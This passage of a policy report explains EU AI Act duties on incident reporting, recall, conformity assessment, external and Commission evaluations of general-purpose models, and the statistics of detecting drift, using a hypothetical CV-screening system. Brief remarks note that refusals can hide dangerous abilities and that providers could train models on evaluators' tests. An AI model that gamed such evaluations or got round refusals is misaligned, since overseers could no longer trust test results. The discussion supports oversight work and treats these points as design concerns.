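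A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. The Commission takes "immediately" to mean within 24 hours. If the provider cannot be reached, which under the Commission's draft guidance includes not answering for 24 hours, the deployer takes on the provider's obligations and might have to investigate software whose code it has never seen.

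### Models and the AI Office

Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents. They must report relevant information and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay", and inform national authorities where appropriate. Article 55 sets no deadline in days, so the Code's deadlines matter mainly as a way for signatories to show compliance.

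Article 3(49) defines "serious incident" only for AI systems, so the term is awkward to apply to a model. A system that rejects job applicants affects a person's rights fairly directly, but the model it is built on may be inside thousands of products. The Commission refers providers to the Code and to its guidelines on general-purpose models for how to apply the term.

The Code tries to make companies less reluctant to report. Its signatories agree that a report does not amount to admitting wrongdoing, as Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) say in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required a report on the attack on the platform Hugging Face in 2026, while Hennis doubts that it required one for a different incident that year.

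The AI Office will also receive the reports on high-risk systems that it supervises, such as a model developer's own hiring assistant. The deadlines stay the same, but a different country may receive the information. Under Article 73, ordinary reports go to the state where the incident occurred. Under the amended Article 75 in the Official Journal of the European Union, the Office forwards the information to the state where the provider or its legal representative is based. If an assistant from a developer represented in Ireland discriminates against applicants in Spain, the Office must therefore tell the Irish authority. The Spanish authority should still hear from the employer if the employer has noticed the discrimination.

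### Correction, withdrawal and recall

Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaches the Act must immediately bring it into compliance, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate, whether or not there has been a serious incident. Withdrawal stops further supply. Recall means getting the system back from deployers or taking it out of service, which a provider can do for an online system by switching it off. The provider must also inform its distributors and, where applicable, deployers. This matters for the CV-sorter because other employers may be using the same version without having noticed anything wrong.

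The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a serious-incident report. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), these can include recalling the product, withdrawing it or banning its supply. The authority must also notify the Commission immediately and, if the case concerns fundamental rights, inform the bodies that protect those rights, such as an equality body.

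Article 79 sets out the fuller procedure for a system that presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The authority evaluates whether the system complies with the Act. If it does not, the authority orders the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days, or sooner if the authority or other product law requires it. If the operator fails to act, the authority can provisionally restrict or ban the system on its national market. It informs the other member states and the Commission, and the measure counts as justified if none of them objects within three months.

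A system can also comply with the Act and still be dangerous. The Act requires only an appropriate level of accuracy and an acceptable remaining risk, so a careful provider may release a system that later does harm. For example, the firm might have tested the CV-sorter on representative applications in 2027, before the chain began to receive short applications by phone. In such cases, Article 82 lets the authority require measures against the risk after consulting the relevant rights body. The provider must then apply the correction to every affected system in the Union.

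Article 82 is useful against drift because the authority does not have to find a mistake in the original assessment. But it probably does not apply to older systems, because the exemption in Article 111 also covers Article 82.

Latham & Watkins put the maximum fine for failing to report at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 99(4), which sets that ceiling, does not list the reporting duty in Article 73 among those it covers, so most providers may instead face penalties set by national law. The Omnibus removes this doubt for companies that the AI Office supervises by applying the ceiling to any infringement of the Act.

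### The CV-sorter case, day by day

On Monday 5 June 2028, the firm's compliance manager opens the chain's latest monthly totals. Several thousand people over 50 have applied since the warehouse opened in March, and they have been shortlisted at 70% of the rate of younger applicants. She calls the chain that afternoon. Both companies are now arguably aware of a serious incident, so a report is due by Tuesday 20 June at the latest.

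On 6 June, the chain suspends the CV-sorter and informs the market surveillance authority. Recruiters start sorting applications by hand. The firm saves the current model and logs, and cancels a routine update planned for that night.

Over the next two days, the data team shortens a sample of full CVs without removing any qualifications. The shortened versions score much lower on a copy of the system. Older applicants at the warehouse have submitted more short CVs than younger ones, so a link between the system and the gap is reasonably likely, and the firm can no longer wait until 20 June to report.

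It sends an incomplete report on Friday 9 June. The report describes the gap, the suspension and the test, but it is not yet known how many people lost a place or whether other customers have the same problem. The authority notifies the Commission and informs the equality body.

The authority has until 16 June to take appropriate measures. It might tell the firm not to supply this version to new customers and to keep all relevant records. Meanwhile, the firm warns the other employers that use this version. Two of them find similar gaps and suspend the system.

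By 26 June, the firm has retrained the CV-sorter on more short applications and checked the results against its plan for foreseen changes. It has told the authority about the change and kept the old version, so it can release the update. The chain starts using the CV-sorter again, and the firm sends a complete report in July, when the first monthly totals after the update arrive.

The companies in this example meet every deadline, yet the authority receives the first report about three months after the harm began. Rejected applicants may have taken other jobs by then. Correcting the system does not in itself reopen their applications, and Article 73 does not require the firm to find the applicants.

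### Near misses and slow harms

Suppose a recruiter had spotted the problem on the first day, before rejecting anyone. The system would have failed in the same way, but there would be no serious incident because the failure led to none of the listed harms. Article 73 does not require reports of such near misses, even though they can reveal the same fault while it is still easy to correct.

Other Union laws on infrastructure go further. The European Commission's draft notes that the NIS2 Directive, the Union's cybersecurity law, requires essential companies to report incidents *capable of* causing severe disruption. The Code of Practice also covers near misses, but mainly as evidence for a company's own risk management. Hennis explains that signatories must reassess their safety framework if serious incidents or near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable, and must consider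 near misses when identifying risks.

The Act does cover some near misses. Under Article 20, a provider that learns its high-risk system presents a risk must immediately investigate and inform the authority, even if nobody has been harmed yet. Deployers have a similar duty under Article 26. These provisions would cover the recruiter's discovery if it pointed to a continuing risk of discrimination. They are less likely to cover a fault that seems isolated, and the provider usually decides whether a fault is isolated before the authority can compare it with reports from elsewhere.

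Slow harms are harder to fit into the rules. If the CV-sorter lowered older applicants' chances of being shortlisted from 20% to 19%, about 1,000 of every 100,000 such applicants would lose a place, but each employer would see a difference that could easily be due to chance. No one would become aware of the harm on a particular day, and the Commission might not consider a one-point fall a significant interference with rights, however many people it affected.

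Tech Policy Press' *EU regulations are not ready for multiagent AI incidents* criticises the draft for concentrating on single failures of single systems and assuming a simple causal relationship. The criticism is strongest where several AI systems interact. For instance, if a chatbot writes applications and a CV-sorter ranks them, each provider may think its product did not cause the result. The draft does cover some cumulative harm from a single system, since one of its examples is a biometric system that *frequently* misidentifies people of certain ethnic backgrounds. It can therefore cover a large, visible pattern, but it leaves a gap for patterns that are small or spread across several providers.

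There are still good reasons for a high threshold. A system that is right 98% of the time makes 20,000 mistakes in a million decisions, and no authority could examine them all. Taylor Wessing describes the threshold for rights infringements as a way to prevent a flood of reports. Authorities must also decide within seven days what to do about each report they receive, and many national authorities are still being set up. If trivial reports took up their time, they might respond more slowly to a dangerous system.

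A low reporting threshold could also discourage companies from looking for faults. The authority that receives a report can order a recall, and an engineer who expects a fine for recording a near miss may choose not to record it. The under-reporting of medical device failures suggests that even a clear legal duty does not guarantee reports.

These arguments persuade me that the procedure in Article 73 should not apply to every near miss. They are weaker as arguments against collecting reports of near misses at all. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines nine safety-critical industries with US policy in mind, considers voluntary reporting channels alongside mandatory thresholds. The Union could likewise keep compulsory reports for serious harm and let companies report near misses confidentially, or as quarterly totals, to a body that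 does not impose fines. A one-point fall in shortlisting rates might mean little in one firm's figures and become noticeable only when someone combines them with figures from twenty other firms.

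## The legal role of external auditors and evaluators

When the software firm retrained its CV-sorter in June 2028, it did not need anyone's approval to release the new version. This is by design: for hiring tools and most other sensitive uses in Annex III, the provider carries out the conformity assessment alone, and no external auditor has to examine the system before or after release.

The involvement of notified bodies is compulsory for some biometric systems and many regulated products, but not for the CV-sorter. *Notification*, a page by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes it more broadly as compulsory for high-risk AI systems.

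### How providers assess their own systems

Points 2 to 8 of Annex III cover critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of these systems must follow a procedure called internal control, which involves no notified body. A provider could still hire an audit company, and a customer might insist on this before signing a contract. But the auditor's report would have no formal effect under the Act, and the provider would still have to do its own assessment.

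Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out a short procedure. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, and examines its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements of Section 2. It also verifies that its development process and post-market monitoring match that documentation. Annex VI does not prescribe a particular test or bar the engineer who wrote the documentation from also checking it.

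Nobody has to repeat these checks later unless the provider substantially modifies the system. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that Annex VI has no counterpart to the follow-up audits that notified bodies carry out. The firm must keep monitoring the CV-sorter under Article 72, but it assesses its own monitoring arrangements only once. If the firm stops reading the monthly totals a year later, an outsider will probably find out only if the market surveillance authority asks.

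### When a biometric system needs a notified body

Point 1 of Annex III covers biometric systems that identify people at a distance, sort them into categories by their physical features, or infer their emotions. Even these systems require outside assessment only in some cases. A provider that has applied harmonised standards for the requirements of Section 2 may choose between internal control and a notified body. It must use a notified body if it has applied the standards only in part, or if no standards exist and the Commission has not issued its own technical specifications. If a standard was published in the Official Journal with a restriction, the notified body needs to assess only the restricted part.

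Outside assessment is therefore largely a substitute for missing standards. The standard on quality management does not change this, because it covers Section 3 and the missing standards are for Section 2. If those are still missing in December 2027, every provider of a new high-risk biometric system will need a notified body. Once they are complete, providers who follow them can assess themselves instead, so the number of compulsory audits could fall.

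Providers can normally choose any notified body, but if police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, the market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place. In many countries this may be the data protection authority. The authority does not depend on the provider for business, but it will later have to supervise a system it approved.

### What the notified body does

Suppose a company sells cameras that identify banned fans in a stadium crowd. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the company applies to a notified body and submits documentation on the cameras and on its quality management system. It must also declare that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body, which keeps it from applying to several and choosing the most lenient. Small and mid-sized companies can submit simplified documentation, which the notified body must accept.

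The notified body first assesses whether the company's quality management system satisfies Article 17, then examines the technical documentation. Where relevant and necessary, the company must give it full access to the training, validation and testing data, by remote connection if appropriate. The notified body may ask for more evidence or further tests, and must carry out adequate tests itself if it is not satisfied with the company's.

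The notified body can inspect the trained model and its parameters only if it needs them to assess compliance, has exhausted all other reasonable means, and gives reasons for its request. Laws on intellectual property and trade secrets still apply. The body can still find many faults without the parameters. For example, it could run its own photographs through the cameras' software and count the false matches for each ethnic group. It might request access to the model if one group fared much worse and neither the data nor the tests explained why.

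If the system meets the requirements, the notified body issues a certificate. Otherwise, it must refuse and explain its reasons in detail. A company whose training data don't meet the requirements must retrain the system before applying again.

The notified body's work continues after release. The company must tell it about any change that could affect the system's compliance or intended purpose, and the notified body decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. The maker of a CV-sorting system decides for itself whether a change needs a new assessment, until an authority objects.

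The notified body must also carry out periodic audits to check that the company maintains and applies its quality management system, which includes its arrangements for monitoring. Point 5 of Annex VII does not set an interval for these audits, whereas the EU's medical device regulation requires most such audits at least once a year. The notified body may retest the AI system during an audit but does not have to. A forthcoming European standard, prEN 18285, may make audits more uniform. According to VDE, a German technical association, it will describe the phases of an assessment and the types of evidence for each requirement.

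These audits also provide limited information about how the system performs in use. Annex VII gives the notified body access to the premises where the company designs, develops and tests its systems, but does not mention the places where customers use them, such as the stadium. If guards there keep stopping the wrong people, the auditor depends on the company having collected that information from its customer. The gap in access to deployers' data therefore affects outside audits as well as the provider's own monitoring.

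The notified body gives its audit report to the provider. Under Article 45, it must also inform the national authority that designated it when it issues, refuses, suspends or withdraws a certificate, but this notice contains much less than the full report.

Under *Article 44* of the AI Act, certificates last at most four years for Annex III systems and five for Annex I systems, and the provider can renew them after a reassessment. If a system stops meeting the requirements, the notified body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the provider corrects the problem by a deadline the body sets. The provider can appeal the body's decision. An Annex III certificate issued in December 2027 could remain valid until December 2031, so the quality of the audits during those four years matters more than the expiry date.

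### Regulated products after the Omnibus

Products such as medical devices and lifts already have assessment procedures under their own product laws, and Article 43(3) adds the AI Act's requirements to those procedures. Article 43(3) applies to products covered by the laws in Section A of Annex I, but not to those covered by Section B, which includes the laws on vehicles, aviation and machinery.

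Some of the older procedures suit AI poorly. In one, a notified body examines a specimen of the product, and the manufacturer then makes sure that the units it produces match. Jacobs and three colleagues at Germany's accreditation body argue that a single inspection like this is inconclusive for systems that keep learning or whose workings are opaque. An assessor also needs to know how the company would respond if the system's behaviour changed. The accreditation body vets assessors and so has some interest in thorough assessment, but the reasoning does not depend on that interest.

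The original Article 43(3) let notified bodies examine an AI system's data and test the system, but did not add a review of the company's quality management where the product law had none. The Commission's Omnibus proposal would have added this review and deleted the references to data access and testing. Jacobs and colleagues warned that some notified bodies might then assess the organisation without assessing the AI.

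The legislators kept both parts in the final text, published in the Official Journal of the European Union. The assessment must cover the quality management system, and the provisions of Annex VII on data, tests and access to the model apply too. Point 5 also applies, so notified bodies must return for periodic audits. A lift manufacturer may therefore face closer outside checks on its monitoring than a company whose software helps screen job applicants.

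Not every manufacturer will face these checks. Some product laws let a company assess itself if it follows harmonised standards, and the Omnibus keeps this option for companies that also follow standards or common specifications covering all of Section 2. The reference to point 5 seems to have little effect on companies that assess themselves, because no notified body is involved to carry out the audits.

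The option is also hard to reconcile with Article 6, which classes a product as high-risk only if the product law *requires* outside assessment. On a strict reading, a product whose manufacturer can avoid outside assessment would not be high-risk. Jacobs and colleagues reject this reading because it would leave the rule on self-assessment with nothing to apply to. The amended text supports them, since it provides that a high-risk classification does not affect the manufacturer's choice of procedure.

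They also identify a gap that the Omnibus does not close. Most custom-made medical devices need no outside assessment, even if they belong to a dangerous class, so AI used as a safety component in them is not high-risk under Annex I. The makers of that AI therefore don't have to undergo the audit or, unless Annex III covers the system, follow the other high-risk rules.

### Which bodies may assess AI

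A national authority designates each notified body only for certain types of system. The Omnibus added a list of codes that combine the product law or biometric use with the technology, such as text processing, image processing, or generative AI. A separate code covers emerging technologies, including AI agents. A body that knows how to test image recognition in medical scanners is therefore not automatically allowed to assess a generative system.

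Notified bodies that already work under the product laws in Section A may assess high-risk AI before they are designated under the Act, if their existing designation included checks of their independence, professional competence and expertise in AI. They must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028.

The Omnibus does not make clear what happens on that date. Its preamble says the interim powers last for 18 months from 27 July 2026, so they would end in January 2028. The high-risk rules for Annex I products start only in August 2028. On this reading, existing bodies could use the powers only for early assessments, and would need a full designation before any manufacturer was required to use them. Article 43(3) sets only a deadline for applying, which suggests that a body that applied on time could continue while awaiting a decision. The article carries more legal weight than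 the preamble, but a manufacturer planning a launch for late 2028 would be wise to ask its notified body about the status of its application.

### Arguments for and against self-assessment

The legislators relied on providers mainly because of expertise. According to the Act's preamble, professional certifiers have experience mainly in product safety, while most Annex III systems involve different risks, so the Act limits outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". A lift inspector, for example, may not know how to assess software that ranks job applicants. The provider's engineers know the software far better, but that does not make them impartial.

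Self-assessment is also faster. If the firm had needed a notified body's approval for every change that could affect compliance, it might have waited weeks or months to correct the CV-sorter in June 2028, because Annex VII sets no deadline for the decision and few bodies have been designated so far. The cost of compulsory audits could also favour large firms, because a company with three customers may need almost as much documentation as one with three hundred.

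Jacobs and colleagues note that a provider can still be held liable for its product after passing a conformity assessment, which gives it a reason to be careful. But this incentive is weaker for many Annex III systems, because EU product liability rules mainly cover injury and damage to property or data. They do not, for example, compensate someone for not getting a job interview.

The commercial incentives in hiring support the same conclusion. The chain, not the applicants, pays for the CV-sorter. If the system rejects good candidates, the chain never meets them and has little reason to complain to the firm. Even an honest firm could unknowingly settle questions the Act leaves to it, such as which metrics to use, in its own favour.

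Outside audits would only partly solve this problem. Notified bodies are usually private organisations under contract to the companies they assess, and Jacobs and colleagues cite scholars who criticise the Act for relying on them. A body that depends on repeat business may hesitate to refuse a certificate. Notified bodies have failed in other sectors, as a later section describes.

The arguments from speed and cost are strongest against approval before release and weaker against an audit every year or two, which need not delay any update. Article 43(6) lets the Commission extend Annex VII, "or parts thereof", to the other Annex III systems without a new law from Parliament and Council, though either could object. The Commission could arguably extend only the periodic audits and the review of quality management they depend on. Before doing so, it must consider how well internal control works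 and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. It will have little evidence on internal control until providers have used the procedure for some time, and that evidence may be slow to appear because nobody outside the company has to check the results.

### External evaluators of general-purpose models

The Act does not require the developer of the language model inside the CV-sorter to use outside evaluators either. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, but does not specify who must do this. The commitment to use outside evaluators comes from the Code of Practice, which the Commission and the member states' AI Board have confirmed as an adequate voluntary tool, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

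Signatories to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) commit to having qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the two exceptions. A signatory does not need external evaluators if the model is comparably safe to one that has already been through the process, or if the signatory cannot find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts.

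Both exceptions are sensible, but both depend on the provider's judgement. The first means companies do not have to commission a full set of tests for every minor version. However, two models with similar benchmark scores may behave differently once one of them can use a web browser or run for days unattended. The second allows for a shortage of evaluators. The Code suggests an open call lasting 20 business days as one way to search. A signatory that finds nobody may still release the model, but it must account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

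Evaluators should have adequate access, which can go well beyond typing questions into a chatbot. The Future of Life Institute lists several forms:

- *activations*, the numbers inside the model as it processes a prompt
- *gradients*, which show how small changes inside the model would alter its output
- *logits*, the raw scores from which the model selects its next word
- *chains of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers
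- versions of the model with the fewest safety measures

The last of these is useful because a model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still be able to. Testing only the public version shows how well the refusals work, but not what would happen if a user bypassed them.

The Code has separate provisions for post-market monitoring. Signatories give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, its chains of thought, and the corresponding version with the fewest safety measures. The exception for comparably safe models also applies here. Signatories publish criteria for choosing among applicants and agree not to train their models on the evaluators' tests without permission.

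Companies that sign the Code also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who publish their findings, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules, such as those on users' data and public safety. A company can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. This makes the Code's evaluators the only outside examiners in the Act's system with a clear way to tell the public what they found. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* still asks for a more robust "safe harbor", and for more detail on evaluation before and after release. The request is reasonable, because the promise binds only signatories, and an evaluator facing a lawsuit may want firmer protection than a voluntary commitment.

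How much access evaluators need was disputed during the drafting. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, objected that a draft went "far beyond" existing norms by promising evaluators time, engineering support, computing power and "non-restrictive" access. It said the usual practice was to give selected assessors access under strict security and confidentiality rules. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box*, argue that evaluators must see inside a model to uncover hidden risks, and propose technical safeguards that would let them do this remotely without exposing the company's secrets. The objection has some force, since a thief could exploit any additional copy of a model or route into it, but this is a stronger reason to secure evaluators' access than to limit its depth.

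### Evaluations by the Commission

The Commission can also examine general-purpose models, and its powers of access are the widest in the Act. It would normally start with documents. *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*, reproduced by Springlex, allows it to ask a provider for technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance.

*Article 92* of the AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose AI model when the provider's information is not enough to assess compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation on its behalf. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

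Article 92 mentions access through programming interfaces and to source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, specifies much more. The Commission may demand the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and access to the infrastructure that hosts it. It may inspect and modify the system's state while interacting with the model. Access can extend to everything the provider's employees have, and may go further if the purpose of the evaluation justifies it. The Commission's decision requesting access can also set a minimum connection speed, so that a provider cannot formally comply by offering an interface too slow for thousands of tests.

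The Commission may also require the provider to disable any logging that could record its tests, to the extent necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A provider that can read the tests could train the model to do well on them or prepare its defence in advance. Signatories to the Code only promise not to train on evaluators' tests, whereas the Commission can prevent providers from seeing its tests at all. But logs also help a provider notice break-ins, so the Commission must assess experts' security protocols before appointing them, and the experts must maintain those protocols throughout their appointment.

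When assessing an expert's independence, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the expert has had contracts with the provider concerned or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider whether it has appointed the expert before. None of these facts automatically disqualifies an expert, which leaves the Commission some discretion. This flexibility is probably necessary, because the people who know most about testing advanced models have often learned it by working for the models' developers. A rigid ban on such ties might leave the Commission with inexperienced experts.

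The regulation requires experts to stay independent during their appointment, declare their interests and keep what they learn confidential, but it does not require them to report a job they take with the provider a month after the appointment ends. The rules are stricter for outside lawyers and technical advisers who see the Commission's confidential files on a provider's behalf. They must report certain later jobs, including jobs with the provider, for three years after the investigation ends.

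An evaluation can lead the Commission to act under Article 93, which is reproduced in *CHAPTER IX* by the law firm Hannes Snellman. The Commission can ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation also lets the Commission temporarily keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, based on a preliminary finding of an infringement.

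Article 92 and the implementing regulation give the Commission power to investigate models, but neither requires it to evaluate any model at regular intervals or to publish its findings. A model could therefore stay on the market for years without the Commission testing it.

### Alerts from the scientific panel

The Act's scientific panel has 60 independent scientists, according to the European Commission. Under Article 90, the panel can prompt the Commission to act by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk. The alert must give reasons and describe the relevant facts.

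Under Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, at least a simple majority of the members must support an alert, which means 31 of 60. The AI Office must process the complete alert within two weeks of receiving it, under Springlex's *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts*. It may request information, start an evaluation, ask for corrective measures, or close the alert without doing any of these.

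The majority requirement protects companies from alarms raised by one or two members, but it may slow the panel down when only a few specialists understand a risk. The panel also has no power of its own to inspect a model. It can ask the Commission to request information from a provider, and otherwise relies on what its members find themselves. A researcher who suspects that a model has a hidden dangerous ability may therefore have to persuade 30 colleagues before anyone has seen the best evidence.

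### What national authorities can see

The market surveillance authority is the outsider most likely to examine the CV-sorter. Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, the firm must give the authority full access to the documentation and the training, validation and test data it needs for its work. The authority can get the source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance, and if checks based on the data and documentation have been exhausted or proved insufficient. It must give reasons for requesting the code.

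Source code may reveal less than expected about a machine learning system, because the code mostly describes how the system learns and runs, while the parameters contain what it has learned. Annex VII expressly gives notified bodies access to a model's parameters as a last resort, but the corresponding paragraph of Article 74 mentions only source code. An authority might argue that "source code" includes parameters, and a provider might dispute this.

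The authority can still use the Union's general regulation on market surveillance, which allows unannounced inspections and lets authorities obtain products under a false identity and take them apart to gather evidence. Article 74 of the AI Act lets them use these powers remotely. An authority could pose as an employer, subscribe to the CV-sorter and submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's age. This would show whether age itself affects the score, but it could miss the problem at the warehouse, where older applicants lost out because they sent shorter CVs.

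Access is harder if the firm built its product on another company's model, because the firm may not hold the data behind that model. The firm and the model's developer must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the firm needs to comply with the Act. Since the Omnibus, failure to do so can lead to a fine. The national authority would probably have to rely on the AI Office for access to the model itself.

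Equality bodies and other bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain the documentation too. Under the amended Article 77, they request it from the market surveillance authority, which must ask the provider or deployer for it if necessary. An equality body investigating the supermarket could therefore see the firm's monitoring plan, but the article doesn't give a rejected applicant the same right.

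### Who examines what

The table compares these arrangements, including a special case for systems that the AI Office supervises, such as a biometric tool that a developer has built on its own model. If such a system needs outside assessment, the Commission is responsible and delegates the work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf. The provider still pays the body directly, but the Commission can withdraw the delegation if the work is poor, so the body has a reason to satisfy the Commission as well as the provider.

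| Who examines | When | With what access | Who pays | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider itself (Annex VI) | Before release and after a substantial modification | Everything it holds | Provider | Provider; authorities on request |
| Notified body (Annex VII) | Before release, at relevant changes and in periodic audits | Documents and data; the model as a last resort | Provider | Provider; the designating authority learns of decisions on certificates |
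| Notified body acting for the Commission (Article 75) | Before release | As above | Provider | Commission and provider |
| External evaluators (Code of Practice) | Before and after release, with exceptions | Versions with few safety measures and chains of thought; sometimes the model's internals | Provider supplies access and resources before release; access is free after release | Provider and AI Office; the public if evaluators publish |
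| Commission or its experts (Article 92) | When information is insufficient or a systemic risk needs investigation | Up to the weights and everything employees can access | Commission | Commission; the provider if proceedings follow |
| Scientific panel (Article 90) | When a majority suspects a risk | No direct access to models | Commission | AI Office, which informs the AI Board of any measures |
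| National market surveillance authority (Article 74) | At any time after release | Documents and data; source code as a last resort | The state, which may recover costs if it finds a breach | The authority; equality and other rights bodies on request |

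## The statistics of detecting failure in a running system

Everyone who monitors or audits an AI system works from a sample of what it does, and samples vary by chance. In any given month, the CV-sorter may shortlist fewer older applicants than younger ones by chance alone, or it may have a real fault that doesn't show in its figures. Statistical theory shows how large a fault must be, and how long it must last, before a given check will probably find it, though theory alone can't show whether a particular product is faulty. These detection limits apply however diligent the provider is.

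### Three kinds of drift

Let X be what a system receives, such as a CV, and Y the true outcome it tries to predict, such as whether the applicant would do the job well. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines three ways in which the data can change after release. The paper is about medicine, but its definitions also apply to hiring.

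| Type | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The inputs, P(X) | The outcome to expect from a given input | A store opens near a university and more students apply |
| Label shift | The share of each outcome, P(Y) | What people with a given outcome look like | A rival chain closes, and more of the applicants are good at the job |
| Concept drift | The outcome to expect from a given input, P(Y given X) | The inputs | Stores install self-checkouts, and experience at a till no longer predicts success |

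Real changes often involve more than one kind of shift. When the supermarket chain let people apply by phone, it received more short CVs, which is a covariate shift. A short CV also stopped being a sign of a weak applicant, which is concept drift.

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) separates all of these from data corruption, a fault upstream of the model. If a file reader starts dropping the second page of every CV, the error rate rises much as it would under concept drift. But retraining would adapt the model to the broken reader, so the firm should repair the reader instead.

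### Why concept drift is invisible at first

Pure concept drift does not change a system's inputs or scores. A hiring system receives the same kinds of CVs and ranks them as before, and only the outcomes show that the rankings have become wrong.

Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, demonstrated this on 1.37 million Lending Club loans covering 11 years. He added artificial deterioration to the data and ran four monitors that did not use repayment records. The monitors tracked the borrowers' features, the model's scores, and two measures of how certain its predictions were. They responded strongly when he altered the borrowers' features. When he altered only the relation between those features and repayment, every measure stayed exactly the same in every period. This result was inevitable because none of the monitors used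 the data he had changed, so the experiment illustrates a logical limit and doesn't estimate how often the problem occurs.

The wait for true outcomes depends on the use. Solozobov puts it at 30 to 180 days in fraud detection and 12 to 36 months in consumer credit. *What Changed?* (2026) measured how such a delay affects the detection of concept drift. A detector needed 1,300 cases to detect the drift when outcomes arrived promptly, 2,300 when they arrived 1,000 cases late, and 3,300 when they were 2,000 cases late. The delay did not affect its ability to detect changes in the inputs.

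In hiring, the chain must wait a year to learn whether a recruit has stayed a year, and it never learns whether a rejected applicant would have. If the CV-sorter starts to reject good cashiers but the people it shortlists are still good, every outcome the chain records will look fine. A lender likewise never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help. To detect these errors, someone has to let a few low-ranked cases through, or at least judge them without seeing the ranking. A lender might approve a small random share of the applications it would otherwise reject, and recruiters judge low-ranked CVs without seeing the ranking in the CV-sorter's monitoring plan.

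Providers can also watch for indirect signs of failure, such as falling confidence or growing disagreement between several models. These signs can miss failures because a model can be confidently wrong, and models trained on the same old data may all make the same mistakes. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) makes the general point that nobody can accurately estimate a loss of performance from new inputs alone without making assumptions about how the data have changed.

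The opposite mistake is to treat every change in the inputs as a failure. Solozobov cites a study of supply-chain models in which every test for a change in the inputs gave a highly significant result, but none of the changes mattered in practice. An alarm about inputs is a reason to investigate but rarely a reason to switch a system off.

### Measuring a change in the inputs

Banks commonly track their applicants with the *population stability index*, or PSI:

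PSI = Σ (p − q) ln(p/q)

Here q is the share of cases in a category at launch, p is the share now, and the sum runs over all the categories. Suppose 20% of CVs were short, 50% medium and 30% long at launch, and the shares were 45%, 40% and 15% after the warehouse opened. The three categories contribute 0.203, 0.022 and 0.104, so the PSI is about 0.33.

A PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, and one of 0.25 or more means a substantial change, according to a rule of thumb that *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) traces to a textbook on credit scoring. Under this rule, the firm would investigate. But the rule doesn't adjust for the number of cases or categories. With ten categories, 500 CVs at launch and 100 this month, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.11, so a small employer would often see a change where there was none.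 With 100,000 CVs in each period, a PSI of 0.01 would be strong evidence of a real change, but under the rule it would count as no substantial change.

Rare categories can also distort the PSI. A category that grows from 0.5% of applicants to 8% adds 0.21 by itself, and one that was empty at launch makes the PSI infinite. Near the threshold, sampling variation can determine the result. *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022) simulated a change with a PSI of roughly 0.25, and 27.5% of the samples fell below the threshold. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) derives a standard error for the PSI, which lets a company replace the rule of thumb with a statistical test that accounts for sample size.

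### What one month of data can show

The chain can compare how often the CV-sorter shortlists different groups without waiting for outcomes. Suppose 500 older and 500 younger people apply each month, and the system shortlists 30% of each group. If the rate for older applicants then falls to 24%, 30 fewer of them are shortlisted each month.

Each month, the firm runs a standard two-sided test of the difference between two proportions at the 5% level. With these numbers, chance produces differences with a standard deviation of about 2.8 percentage points, so the test triggers an alarm when the observed gap exceeds about 5.5 points. The true gap is 6 points, only slightly above that threshold, so the observed gap will often fall below it. The test has about a 57% chance of detecting the problem in any given month and an 18% chance of missing it two months in a row.

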